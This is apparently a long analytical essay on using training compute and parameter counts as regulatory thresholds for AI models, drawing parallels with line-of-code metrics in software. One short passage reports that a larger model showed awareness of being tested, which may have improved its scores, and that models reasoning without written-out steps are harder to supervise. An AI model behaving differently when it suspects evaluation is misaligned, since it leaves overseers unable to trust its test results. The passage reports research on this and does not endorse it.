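A model's capabilities also depend on its training data. Suppose two developers use equal compute and reach equal loss, but one removed all research on viruses from its data. Their models could get similar general scores and still differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a dangerous virus. The 2023 American executive order accounted for data that could increase risk by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

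The case for a link between general and dangerous capability rests mainly on dual use. Heim and Koessler give the example of automated hacking, which serves both attackers and defenders. Developers want models that are good at programming, and a model that understands software well enough to repair it has much of the ability needed to attack it. The argument is plausible, particularly for hacking, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much danger comes with a given amount of compute.

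### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models could do more damage, both because they can do more and because more people will rely on them. The amount of damage also depends on access, safeguards, and how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

The limited evidence from Anthropic on behaviour points the other way. The company ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions, on four models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores are better.

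| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may have improved its behavior. He also accepts OpenAI's finding that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This makes them harder to supervise, because developers look for problems partly by reading that reasoning.

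So the same increase in compute might make a model more able to cause harm, less inclined to do so and harder to monitor. Nobody has measured how these effects combine. To plot harm against compute, a regulator would also need records of serious incidents involving many models of different sizes, which would exist only after the harm had occurred.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. The weak links between compute and harm support her argument, because uncertainty accumulates at each step. Suppose compute predicts loss, loss predicts general capability, general capability predicts dangerous capability, and dangerous capability predicts harm, each with a correlation of 0.8. If the relationships were linear and their errors unrelated, the correlation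 between compute and harm would be 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and compute would account for only about a sixth of the variation in harm.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds. They argue that an initial filter only has to select a manageable group of models for closer testing that includes most of the dangerous ones, so it doesn't have to measure risk.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a threshold selects 60 models, including 18 of those 20. The other 42 aren't dangerous, and the regulator can't tell from the threshold which of the 60 is the worst. But the regulator now has only 60 models to examine instead of 1,000, and has missed only two dangerous ones. Doctors use age in much the same way when they offer a scan to everyone over 50.

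I find this reply logically convincing, but it depends on the dangerous models being above the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models counts against it, because some models below 10^26 operations advanced the state of the art. A filter can tolerate a loose relationship between compute and risk among ordinary models, but if the most capable models fall below the threshold, they never get the closer testing. This is a problem for the American threshold in particular, because the disclosure doesn't show how many of the models were also below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

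Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. For that reason, he considers loss a much better indicator of capability than compute. Heim and Koessler partly anticipated this in 2024, when they accepted that compute would need other metrics alongside it if scaling laws stopped holding or compute became a worse proxy.

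### How much of the software critique still applies

The most damaging complaint about line counts was that more lines didn't mean better software. According to the scaling law, more training compute does produce a better model, provided that the developer keeps the same methods and the same kind of data, but only in the sense that the model predicts text better. Hoffmann's team varied parameters and tokens deliberately, so a hidden third factor doesn't explain their relationship with loss in the way that class size explained the coupling metrics' results.

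The complaint about borrowed formulas still applies fully to scaling laws. The constants E, A and B depend on the developer's data, tokens and training methods, just as COCOMO's constants depended on the kind of software and the organisation that wrote it. Using the 2023 relationship between compute and test scores to judge DeepSeek-V3 would have been the same sort of mistake as estimating the cost of a bank's software with constants from another industry. A legal threshold is especially prone to this error because it applies one number to every developer.

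Software researchers rarely asked whether larger programs did more harm, and scaling laws can't answer that question for AI because they predict only loss.

The scaling law also doesn't help anyone choose a threshold. Ten times more compute removes the same third of the remaining gap whether a developer goes from 10^23 to 10^24 or from 10^25 to 10^26. The curve has no bend at which models become dangerous. Like McCabe with his limit of 10, legislators who write 10^25 or 10^26 into a statute have to justify the number on other grounds, such as which existing models they want to cover.

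## Parameter counts as a regulatory threshold

The parameter count is the closest AI equivalent of a line count, because both measure the finished product. Counting the lines of ordinary code that come with a model would be of little use, because engineers can run a small model and a very large one with the same short program and different parameters.

Parameter counts differ from line counts in two ways that make them a better basis for a rule. An AI developer chooses the number of parameters before training starts, so a regulator could have the figure as early as a compute estimate. Parameters are also harder to waste than lines of code. Several lawmakers have tried using parameter counts in rules.

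### Laws and bills that use parameters

Under *Recital 98* of the EU AI Act, a model should count as general and widely capable if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next token. The recital says that generality "could, inter alia, also" depend on the number of parameters, so having a billion is one sign of a general-purpose model rather than a definition.

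Parameters appear again in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model as having systemic risk. The number of parameters is first on the list, but the annex gives no figure for it.

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had "at least tens of billions of parameters" and was good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model had to meet both conditions, so one with 9 billion parameters fell outside the definition whatever it could do. The NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency, noted that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without the size requirement.

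The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill from March 2026, uses a lower number. It says a foundation model "generally" has at least a billion parameters. The company behind such a model would have to make disclosures if the model also met one of four other tests, such as having over 10 million monthly users or taking more than 10^26 operations to train. The Federal Trade Commission could update the figures for users, downloads and compute. The bill doesn't list the parameter count among the figures the commission could change, although the word "generally" leaves some room for interpretation.

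In 2023, Massachusetts legislators considered a much blunter rule, *Bill S.31*. Its only numerical test was a billion parameters, and any company operating a generative model of that size would have had to register with the attorney general, carry out regular risk assessments and make the model's text identifiable. The bill defined a parameter as any value "used to control the operation or output" of a model. Read literally, that includes settings users can change, such as the maximum length of an answer. According to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, legislators later folded the bill into a new draft.

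### Why the Commission chose compute

For its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission wanted a test that many developers, including small ones, could easily apply to themselves. It ruled out a list of tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform, because the possible uses are too varied. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office had also considered benchmarks and found them too immature for the purpose.

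The remaining criterion was size. Recital 98 requires a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" but gives no number for the data. A compute threshold avoids this problem by using a single figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

The Commission based its threshold of 10^23 operations on eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters. Here are four of them.

| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
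|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Model F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Model H | 1 billion | Not given | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Model A has the most parameters and used the least compute. It meets the billion-parameter threshold but falls below the compute threshold, while the opposite is true of Model C.

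The Commission gives no test scores, so the table doesn't show which measure is right. But Model A's figures match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and Model C's match Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the developers reported about 69% for Phi-3-mini and about 53% for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B. If those are the right models, ranking this pair by parameter count gives the same order as their scores, while ranking by compute reverses it. Microsoft had selected its training data unusually carefully, which neither measure reflects.

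The conversion from parameters to compute was also unsettled. In April 2025 the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations as typical for training a model with a billion parameters. Three months later the Commission raised it tenfold, to 10^23, by choosing different example models of about the same size. It had decided that some of the earlier examples were unrepresentative because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

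### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's experiment with Gopher and Chinchilla shows most clearly what a parameter count leaves out. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and got 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the totals are:

- **Gopher:** 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 5.0 × 10^23 operations
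- **Chinchilla:** 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 operations

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, which has 280 billion. A parameter threshold between those sizes would have covered Gopher but exempted Chinchilla, the stronger model. Almost any compute threshold would have treated them alike, because they were trained with similar amounts of compute.

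Gopher did worse because it had too little data for its size. With the corrected constants in the scaling formula, limited parameters add about 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited data adds about 0.13. For Chinchilla, the figures are about 0.08 and 0.07. Parameter counts alone would show Gopher's advantage in size but not its larger disadvantage in data.

Heim and Koessler point out that if developers always struck the best balance between parameters and data, training compute would imply the parameter count for any given design. A separate parameter threshold would then add nothing. But many developers train small models for far longer than that balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the Commission's Model C on 60,000. Training a billion-parameter model in Chinchilla's proportions would take 1.2 × 10^20 operations,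 while Model H, with the same number of parameters, took over 5,000 times as many.

### DeepSeek-V3: 671 billion or 37 billion

A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which eight of them process each token. One more expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token.

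DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute estimate depends entirely on which count goes into the formula.

| Count used | Calculation | Result | EU systemic-risk threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Total parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | Above |

Training compute should be calculated from the active parameter count, because experts that the router doesn't pick for a token perform no arithmetic on it. DeepSeek's hardware records confirm that using the total parameter count gives a figure that is too high. The company reported about 2.79 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800 processors. Even if every chip had run continuously at its top 8-bit speed, they would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations, a third of that figure.

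In a footnote to its consultation paper, the AI Office specified active parameters. In the final guidelines, the European Commission defines the number in the compute formula as total parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" models. A developer could easily overlook the word "dense" and use total parameters for a model like DeepSeek-V3. That would overstate the model's compute eighteenfold, and the developer might notify the Commission unnecessarily.

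A law that used parameter counts directly would have to specify total or active parameters, and Recital 98 doesn't. DeepSeek-V3 is about two-thirds larger than Llama 3.1 405B by total parameters but about one-eleventh the size by active parameters. Software has a similar ambiguity, since a program can include a huge library and use only a few of its routines in any one run. The full line count helps estimate how much disk space the program needs, but not how long it will take to run.

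A developer can also nearly double a model's total parameters by doubling the number of experts. If the model still uses eight experts per token, the arithmetic per token hardly changes. Heim and Koessler warn that such designs can change the parameter count a great deal without a matching increase in capability or risk.

### Compressed and distilled models

Developers can also shrink a model after training. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but leaves the parameter count unchanged. Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least, and Heim and Koessler note that it doesn't necessarily make the model less capable. If a developer prunes a quarter of the parameters from a model that has 1.2 billion, the model drops to 900 million and is under Recital 98's figure, although its training compute hasn't changed and it may work almost as well.

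Distillation can change the relationship between size and ability even more. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The table shows results for three of these and for VibeThinker, a small model the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

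| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| VibeThinker | 1.5 billion | 80.3% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 71.5% |

VibeThinker slightly outscored DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics with less than 1/400 of the total parameters, but it scored 25 points lower in science. A small model can evidently become very good at one kind of reasoning, while broad knowledge seems to need more parameters. This partly supports Recital 98, which treats size as a sign of generality. It also weakens the case for using parameter counts to find dangerous models, because a model might need only one skill to be dangerous.

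The gap in science has since narrowed as well. In March 2026 Alibaba reported a GPQA Diamond score of 81.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, compared with 80.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion. But the OpenAI model is sparse, with only about 5 billion active parameters, so the Alibaba model is larger by that count. Neither model would have been near the best in the world at the time.

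Replacing parameters with compute doesn't fix the distillation problem, because the European Commission explicitly lets developers leave out the compute used to train the larger "parent" model.

In some cases, parameter count is the steadier measure. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds and give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. With that much less data, a Griffin model would take much less compute to train than a standard model of the same size, but a parameter threshold would treat the two the same. The article's other examples, including sparse models and small models designed for reasoning, count against parameter thresholds at least as strongly as against compute thresholds.

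### What a parameter count is good for

A line count helps predict maintenance costs, and a parameter count similarly helps estimate what it takes to run a model. The computer has to hold all the parameters in memory, at two bytes each for 16-bit numbers and half a byte each for 4-bit numbers.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
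| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

A recent phone can hold the smallest of these models at 4 bits, and an ordinary laptop can hold the 9-billion-parameter one. The largest needs at least five data-centre chips with 80 GB each, plus some working memory. Memory needs depend on the total parameter count, even for a sparse model, because any expert might be needed next. The active count better predicts how fast the model will run.

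The memory needed to hold a model's parameters matters to a regulator if somebody steals the model or its developer publishes the parameters, because it limits who can run the model. A model that fits on a laptop is much harder to contain than one that needs a server, so a rule that exempts small models exempts the ones that spread most easily. If two models had the same dangerous skill, but one had 9 billion parameters and the other 671 billion, the smaller might well be more worrying.

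The other advantage is that anyone with the parameters can check the count. The parameters are stored in tables, and the count is the sum of the tables' sizes, so a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adds about 16.8 million. Small disputes are still possible because some researchers leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers. With 150,000 tokens and 2,048 columns, that table has about 307 million entries, enough to bring a model with 1.2 billion parameters below a billion.

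Outsiders can't check the leading commercial models in this way because the developers keep the parameters secret. Annex 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to include the number of parameters in the documentation they prepare for companies that build on their models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for this. Developers that sign this voluntary code record the total to at least two significant figures, but only the AI Office can request that number. National authorities and companies building on the model get a range, such as 500 million to 5 billion. Recital 98's figure of one billion falls within that range, so a company given this range can't tell whether the model is above or below one billion.

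## How a fixed threshold changes meaning as technology improves

A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations covers different models over time. Computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, so more developers reach the threshold. Training methods also improve, so a developer can match last year's model with less compute and stay below the threshold. As programming languages and tools improved, lines of code changed meaning in similar ways.

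### Better languages, worse numbers

Capers Jones, then at IBM, reported in 1978 that programmers seemed to become less productive when they moved to a better language. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) describes a control program that takes 5,000 lines in assembly language or 1,500 in C.

| | Assembly | C |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and design | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Coding | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
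| Testing | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Documentation | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Lines per month | 714 | 300 |

The C team finishes eight weeks sooner than the assembly team, yet it appears less than half as productive when measured in lines per week. Analysis, design and documentation take ten weeks in either language, and the C team writes fewer lines in total. Even on coding time alone, the assembly team writes 625 lines a week and the C team 375, because each line of C does more.

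Defect rates mislead in the same way. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones (2012) imagines a program that takes 2,000 lines in C or 1,000 in Java. The C version has 65 defects and the Java version has 50, but that is 32.5 per thousand lines for C and 50 for Java, so the version with more defects looks better. In both versions, 35 of the defects come from requirements, design, documents and faulty repairs, and don't depend on the language.

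Jones also gives figures for a telephone switching system of 1,500 function points written in each of ten languages. Here are the figures for six of the languages (CHILL is a language for telephone exchanges).

| Language | Staff-months | Lines per staff-month | Function points per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 782 | 480 | 1.9 |
| C | 461 | 414 | 3.3 |
| CHILL | 393 | 401 | 3.8 |
| Pascal | 358 | 382 | 4.2 |
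| C++ | 294 | 281 | 5.1 |
| Smalltalk | 195 | 162 | 7.7 |

Suppose the company had set a minimum of 400 lines per staff-month. Only the assembly, C and CHILL teams would have passed, although each of the other seven teams needed less work to build the same system.

Some of these figures are probably estimates, since it seems unlikely that anyone built the same switch ten times. But according to Jones, when developers at the telecommunications company wanted to adopt newer languages, managers resisted because their line counts made the older languages look more productive. He says using line counts for economic comparisons should be considered professional malpractice.

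### Converting lines into function points

Jones also devised the usual remedy, a table that gives the average number of lines per function point in each language. Estimators call the conversion "backfiring". *A Neuro-Fuzzy Method to Improving Backfiring Conversion Ratios* (Wong, Ho and Capretz, 2015) reproduces part of the table from Jones's former company, Software Productivity Research (SPR). The consultancy QSM publishes another, the *Function Points Languages Table*, with data from 2,192 projects.

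| Language | SPR average (range) | QSM average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 320 (213–427) | 119 (25–320) |
| C | 128 (21–235) | 97 (39–333) |
| COBOL | 107 (65–170) | 61 (23–297) |
| C++ | 53 (30–125) | 50 (25–80) |
| Java | 36 (20–51) | 53 (14–134) |

A hypothetical rule covers every program over 100,000 lines. By SPR's averages, a program of 2,000 function points takes 640,000 lines in assembly and 72,000 in Java, so the rule covers the assembly version but not a Java version that does the same job. By QSM's averages, the two versions take 238,000 and 106,000 lines, so the rule covers both. A line of Java does more than a line of assembly in both sets of averages, but the estimates of how much more differ enough to change which versions the rule covers.

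An average ratio can also be badly wrong for a single program. By QSM's figures, 53,000 lines of Java could represent from about 400 to 3,800 function points. Dekkers and Gunter (2000), in *Using "Backfiring" to Accurately Size Software*, explain that the method adjusts only for the programming language and ignores everything else about a project. If one programmer takes twice as many lines as another to write the same feature, the longer version is counted as twice as many function points. Dekkers and Gunter also complain that published tables usually leave out the underlying data and the margin of error, although large outsourcing contracts relied on converted counts.

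The ratios also change over time. Most of QSM's averages fell between its last two releases, so the old and new tables would often give different estimates for the same code. QSM recommends that companies collect their own figures. Wong and colleagues refitted the ratios with a neural network, using data from 241 projects. The average error fell in all seven of their tests, but the share of estimates within 25% of the true size rose in only two.

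### Lines that AI writes

High-level languages made each line do more, and AI coding tools have made lines much easier to produce. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At an organisation described in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), AI-written code rose from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. An employee there could not say how much money the extra lines were worth.

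*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Most of these projects adopted Cursor before April 2025, when the tools were much weaker, so the results may not apply to current tools.

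It isn't clear whether an AI-written line does more or less than a human-written one. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that changes proposed by AI agents scored nearly twice as high for redundancy as changes proposed by people. Yet *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication between files in human-written code, and more comments in AI-written code. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Java functions written by people averaged 13.4 lines, while those written by three AI models averaged between 6.1 and 8.4.

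The tools also differ. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that proposed changes from Claude and Devin were larger than those from people, while Copilot's were smaller. A conversion table would therefore need an entry for each tool, and the entries would go out of date with each new model.

The count also depends on when somebody takes it. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), only 59.4% of the code that AI agents wrote survived into the versions users saved, so 10,000 lines written would become about 5,900 lines saved. Claims about the share of code that AI writes are even less certain. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that Google disclosed no method for its figures. The share Google reported tripled in 18 months, but AI use may have tripled, or Google may have started counting more code as AI-generated.

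### More models above the threshold

Compute is getting cheaper as well. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. Their method has four steps:

1. They project the world's total compute for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one estimate of 3.4 and another of 6.3.
2. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
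3. They assume that the year's largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, then add models at random until it runs out.

They repeat this 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the middle result for each year, followed in brackets by the range that contains 90% of the results.

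| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The totals accelerate because of how developers divide their compute among models of different sizes. Historically, each tenfold range of model sizes has received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it. Each model in the higher range also needs about ten times as much, so every range contains roughly the same number of models. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run uses 10^26 operations, one tenfold range lies above 10^25, and about 15 new models cross that threshold each year. If the largest run uses 10^28, three ranges lie above the threshold and about 45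 new models cross it, close to the 48 forecast for 2028.

Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, six of them released in the previous two months. Linear interpolation between the forecast's totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 29 for that date. The match is close, but it tests only the first few months of the forecast. If that rate of three models a month continued, the total would be about 90 by the end of 2026, which is also within the forecast range.

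Kumar and Manning also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the method's ranges. I find this less reassuring than they do, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their data come from a list of notable models, so they expect their middle estimates to be too low. However, the EU's rules don't cover every model in the count, because some are available only in other countries.

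Better chips, like larger budgets, bring more training runs over a fixed threshold. One estimate used in the forecast is that the performance of AI chips improves 1.65-fold a year. At that rate, if the price of renting a chip stayed the same, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024, roughly Heim and Koessler's figure for 10^25 operations, would cost under $1 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

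### Capable models below the threshold

Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. A model that took 10^26 operations to train with 2023 methods would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2024, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026. In three years, the compute required would fall from the American threshold to well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

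The assumption of a threefold gain is close to a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, uses more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It fits a scaling law in which the same parameters and training data count for more each year, and estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over three years, halving every 14 months would cut the required compute about sixfold, while halving every five months would cut it about 150-fold.

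| Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain | Compute in 2026 to match 10^26 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

In 2026, the model would still be above the EU's threshold at the slow end, but about 15 times below it at the fast end.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues disputed that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate. Earlier work had put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remaining improvement came from the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute. Small models had therefore improved much more slowly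 than large ones. If they are right, one yearly rate can't describe models at both 10^23 and 10^26 operations, and progress may depend on a few large advances whose timing can't be predicted.

Estimates from pretraining loss also miss improvements in post-training. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B, which was eight months older, with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. That would imply that compute efficiency improves about 40-fold a year, but two models from different companies can't establish a general rate, and Llama may have been inefficient for its time.

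Some apparent gains come from compute that a model's total leaves out, such as the compute used to train a teacher model. The total usually also leaves out the experiments developers run to find better methods, which use a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute, which could show how much goes to such work.

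The pace may also be increasing now that AI helps to develop AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. If algorithmic progress had doubled in speed, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, but the estimate doesn't show this, because scores also rise when a company uses more compute.

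### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

McCandlish didn't give totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold each one was. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely exceptions.

Still, the statement is consistent with rapid algorithmic progress. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2023, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 performs as well as one trained with about 1.9 × 10^27 in 2023. The 2023 figure is 19 times the threshold that the Biden administration chose that year, but the 2026 model would fall below the threshold.

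The statement also casts some doubt on the counts of models above each threshold, because those counts rely on outside estimates for companies that don't publish their compute totals. Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models fell by a factor of four after the disclosure. Kumar and Manning's data put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If that figure were also four times too high, the correct one would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

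### Raise it or lower it

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act calls for adjusting the 10^25 threshold as technology changes, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. More efficient hardware, however, is usually a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford that amount.

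Kumar and Manning are mainly concerned about the number of models a fixed threshold would cover. They warn that it could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. They suggest that governments could either lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff, or exclude some models altogether.

The American dispute is about whether to lower the threshold. Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 for large developers, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that federal rules are necessary because advanced AI could lead to biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control. A lower threshold would cover efficient models that the state laws miss, probably including many of Anthropic's own.

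David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October 2026 to a bill drafted by Anthropic. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below the leading models, and that established companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

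Sacks is probably right about the costs. If the duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and 5% for one that earns $40 million. The forecast also supports his point that the rule would reach further over time, since the number of models above 10^25 is projected to roughly double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Anthropic could benefit if rules it can easily afford slow down its smaller rivals.

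But a company-size threshold can exempt small firms however much compute they use. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If Anthropic's threshold applies only to large developers, the definition of "large" matters more to a start-up than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26. Growing companies could still cross both thresholds later, which may be what Sacks means by "eventually".

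His comparison with the leading models is weaker. He puts them at about 10^27 operations, but McCandlish has stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26. Those models are therefore less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Other companies may use much more compute, but a threshold set just under the largest runs would miss some of the strongest competitors.

### Why one number cannot correct both drifts

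Suppose two companies release models in late 2026. The first uses current methods and 7 × 10^24 operations. The second, a start-up, uses 2023 methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the first model is as capable as one that would have taken 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 2023, about six times what the start-up used.

A regulator would want to examine the first model before the second, but no compute threshold can select only the first.

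| Threshold | Efficient, more capable model | Start-up's less capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Covered | Covered |
| 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |

By moving the threshold, a regulator can only trade one kind of mistake for another. Raising it spares the start-up but misses more of the efficient models, while lowering it catches those models along with many more that aren't especially capable.

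A threshold of 10^25 set in 2023 would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026 to keep pace with the largest training runs, which have grown about fourfold a year. To keep covering every model as capable as those it covered in 2023, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, and the gap grows every year.

A regulator could correct a model's compute by multiplying it by the average improvement in methods since a fixed year, which gives the model's "effective compute". The efficient model's 7 × 10^24 operations would become 1.9 × 10^26. But the start-up's model came out in the same year, so its total would also rise 27-fold, to 8.1 × 10^26, and it would still look larger. Conversion tables for lines of code have the same weakness, because an average ratio doesn't show whether a particular program is wordy or concise. To correct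 the total properly, the regulator would have to measure each developer's efficiency by testing its models.

Kumar and Manning examine another option, a threshold that moves with the largest training run. By their middle estimates, a threshold set at one-tenth of that run's compute would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, but it could make it easier for capable models to escape regulation. If one company trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt however capable they were.

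Kumar and Manning note that the choice between raising and lowering a threshold depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't lose that ability when better models appear, although defences may improve. Lawmakers concerned about that danger have a reason to lower the threshold as methods improve, while those who mainly want to watch the newest and least understood models have a reason to raise it.

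## How people respond when a size number has consequences

A 1974 experiment shows that people readily change how they work to suit a goal. But documented cases of programmers padding their code are much rarer than complaints about it. AI laws create the opposite incentive, to keep a number down. The best software evidence on that incentive comes from limits on code complexity.

### Five teams and one task

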